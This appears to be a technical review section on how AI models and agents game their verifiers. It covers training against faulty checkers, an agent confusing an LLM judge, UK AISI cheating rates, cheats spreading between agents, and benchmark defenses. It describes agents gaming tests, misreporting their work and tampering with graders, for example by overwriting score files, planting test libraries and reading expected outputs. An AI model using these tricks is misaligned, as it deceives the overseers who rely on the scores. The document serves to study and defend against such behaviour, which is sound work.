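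A program can game its evaluator by doing nothing. Suppose the evaluator computes the right answer, then frees the memory that held it before running the program. The program may receive the same memory for its output, with the right answer still in it. If so, it passes the correctness check and runs extremely fast.

### Training a model against a faulty verifier

In the cases above, the model doesn't change, and deleting the program removes the exploit. Many developers also use verifiers in training, where the model writes answers, the verifier checks them, and an update makes the accepted kinds of answer more likely. A gap in the verifier can then change how the model answers new problems.

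Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a task with an exploitable verifier. A small Qwen model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so copying the hint was enough to pass. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

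Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Training pushes p up, but correctness falls whenever

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

Before this training, the researchers had trained the model on a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% answers that exploited the gap and 40% answers that the verifier rejects. If the model's own answers started with the same mix, p rose from 60% to 99.4% and q rose from 50% to 98%.

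The starting mix matters because the more of the accepted answers exploit the gap, the more each update favors exploiting it. In a simpler simulation, correctness fell throughout when 50% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and kept rising when 10% were wrong. The experiment with the language model shows how training amplifies an exploit the model has already learned, but not how often a model would discover one.

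Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the training record alone. The verifier gives the same reward to every answer it accepts, right or wrong, so the record looks the same in either case. More data from the same verifier doesn't help. The researchers found that it helped to check a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and use the results to correct each update. Correctness on new prompts then reached 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer.

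Training against a test suite that developers use did far less damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained one copy of a small coding model on 250 short Python problems with their original tests, about three per problem, and a second copy on the same problems with about 105 other tests each. After 400 steps, the second copy was only 0.2 percentage points better on new problems, and the true difference was probably below 0.75 points.

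The original tests rewarded some wrong programs. Zhang examined 2,821 programs that passed the original tests and failed the larger set, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. But the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, their share didn't grow during training, and they looked like ordinary mistakes.

The two experiments probably had different results because copying the hint worked on every prompt in the digit task, while the Python tests missed different mistakes on different problems, so there was no general trick to learn. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained only briefly, so a larger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn one.

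### An agent that confused its judge

The text that a verifier reads can also improperly influence its verdict if the verifier includes a language model. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated phone apps. Its verifier checks every action that changes something against a reference list. Code checks exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model judges free text, such as the content of a message.

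The researchers used the verifier to train an agent. On search tasks, the only action to check was the agent's final message to the user, so the verdict depended mostly on the judge. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complex code. The judge accepted one message that was supposed to name the contact with the most calendar events but contained a long string of template commands and no name. Adding a check on the style of the message stopped this exploit in later experiments.

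Froger and colleagues also tested the verifier on 450 hand-labeled runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were successful. For a language model that judged whole runs by itself, the figure was 53%. The 450 runs came from various models working on the benchmark, apparently not from an agent trained to satisfy this verifier. The 99% therefore doesn't show how accurate the verifier would be on such an agent's runs, just as a test suite's false-accept rate on a weak model's programs doesn't carry over to a strong model's.

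### How often agents cheat

So far, the exploits came from selection or training. Agents also break explicit rules while they work on a task. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 on cybersecurity tests in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text. As The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* explains, the institute counts an action as cheating if the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal and it is outside the task's scope or against the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, each from 475 runs:

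| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates in the table is probably real. Both companies have since released newer models, and cheating may be more or less common in other kinds of tasks.

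Rates like these matter more in a harness that makes many attempts. If a tenth of attempts involve cheating and the attempts are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 involves cheating. A harness that picks the highest-scoring attempt may well pick one that cheated.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. When AISI asked models about their behavior, the models didn't consistently acknowledge their cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

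### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in a team can also copy each other's exploits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong result, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

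Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before they could see any of their teammates' work. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. In a follow-up where agents saw no work by teammates, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included this sentence, and 4 of 68 cheated when it was left out.

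After that, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Agents could find a working method for passing the test in the record, even when it was labeled "rejected".

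Warnings from honest teammates worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was labeled as accepted by the system.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

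A recursive harness can create the same conditions by showing a sub-agent the accepted answers to other parts, or the failed attempts at its own part. Evolutionary harnesses go further by putting high-scoring programs into the prompt as examples to improve on. Vaid's results suggest that a harness should remove known exploits from the material it passes on, not just label them as failures.

Separate contexts may also reduce cheating. When a second problem followed in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% after exposure to an accepted cheat and 32% without it. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

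The study is limited as evidence about harnesses. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. No honest program could pass all the tests, so agents had much more reason to cheat than on a normal task. All the tasks involved programming, and most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The results also depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. None of the experiments used a recursive harness, where a parent agent divides the work and combines the answers.

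### Defenses against tampering and copying

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, describe a set of defenses for a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks. They attacked their own verifiers during development and added a new check after each success. Some of the attacks were:

| Attack | Result on the early verifier | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| A background process overwrites the file that holds the score | Full credit | The score travels through a channel that the agent can't write to |
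| A planted test library reports every test as passed | Full credit | The verifier loads its own test library first |
| A program reads the expected outputs from the disk | 62 of 133 tests passed | The program runs without permission to read them |
| A program stores its outputs and returns them for repeated inputs | 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution | The inputs change on every timed call |

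The first two attacks work because the agent's program runs in the same environment as the grader. The benchmark copies the agent's work into a separate environment, rebuilds the program from its source code, and runs it under an account with few permissions. It also stops the agent's processes before it computes the score. These steps block tampering with the grader, but they don't catch exploits in the source code itself, such as the cache policy without its selection step.

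Making expected outputs unreadable stops a program from copying them at test time, but an agent may have memorized the answers to a public test suite during training. Zeng and colleagues therefore also alter public tests. For example, they change the account balances in tests for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, which changes the right answers. An agent can also guess common answers. In one web page layout task, the same value is correct for most elements, so a program that always returned it would have passed many simple tests. The verifier gives credit for an element only if all of its values are correct.

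### Conditions in code and attacks on the verifier

Checking an output condition takes very little computation. Comparing two numbers would have exposed the faulty cache policies before the harness ran any long-text tasks. Zeng and colleagues similarly give no credit to a program that makes the verifier run fewer tests than planned. But someone has to think of each condition, and Poudel and colleagues added theirs only after a program had exploited its absence.

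Trying to fool a verifier before using it can reveal missing conditions. Ray wrote faulty checkers for math answers, tool calls and code, then tested them with many kinds of generated wrong answers. The checkers accepted 56% to 87% of these answers, depending on the type of task. Ray then added one check at a time to find which ones mattered. For math, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false accepts from 83% to 23%, and a stricter comparison of numbers removed the rest. For code, checking the returned value instead of the printed text cut false accepts from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests removed the rest.

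Ray designed the faults and the wrong answers, so a rate of zero only means that the final checkers handled the mistakes Ray anticipated. A low rate can also be misleading. An existing tool for checking tool calls accepted none of 80 wrong calls, but only because it couldn't read them, so it would presumably have rejected correct calls in the same format.

Sampling from the proposer can reveal gaps in the evaluator that its designer didn't think of. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted which problems would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This method finds only exploits that the model already writes, so it could miss one like the Gaia2 exploit, which grew more complex as training continued.

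### Checking the winner again

A second test with different gaps can catch an exploit that the first one missed. In the example at the start of this section, the winner of 1,000 candidates is an exploit 63% of the time. If a second test rejects 95% of these exploits and accepts every other winner, only about 8% of the winners it accepts are exploits. The second test adds little work because the harness runs it only on the winner.

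The second test should be of a different kind from the first. Checking the cache's size exposed the policies that kept every token. More long-text tasks would not have exposed them, because keeping every token gives good results on all such tasks. In the layout task of Zeng and colleagues, one agent's program passed every public test but gave floating elements (those that text flows around) the wrong size. Only two of the public tests were of the relevant kind, compared with 22 of the hidden tests.

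The agent's own report is a poor substitute for such a test. In that benchmark, the verifier failed 57% of the steps that agents reported as complete without mentioning any problems, compared with 65% of all steps.

The second test has to stay out of the feedback, like the sealed test data in ASPIRE. If the harness keeps searching until a winner passes the second test, the search is optimizing for that test too.
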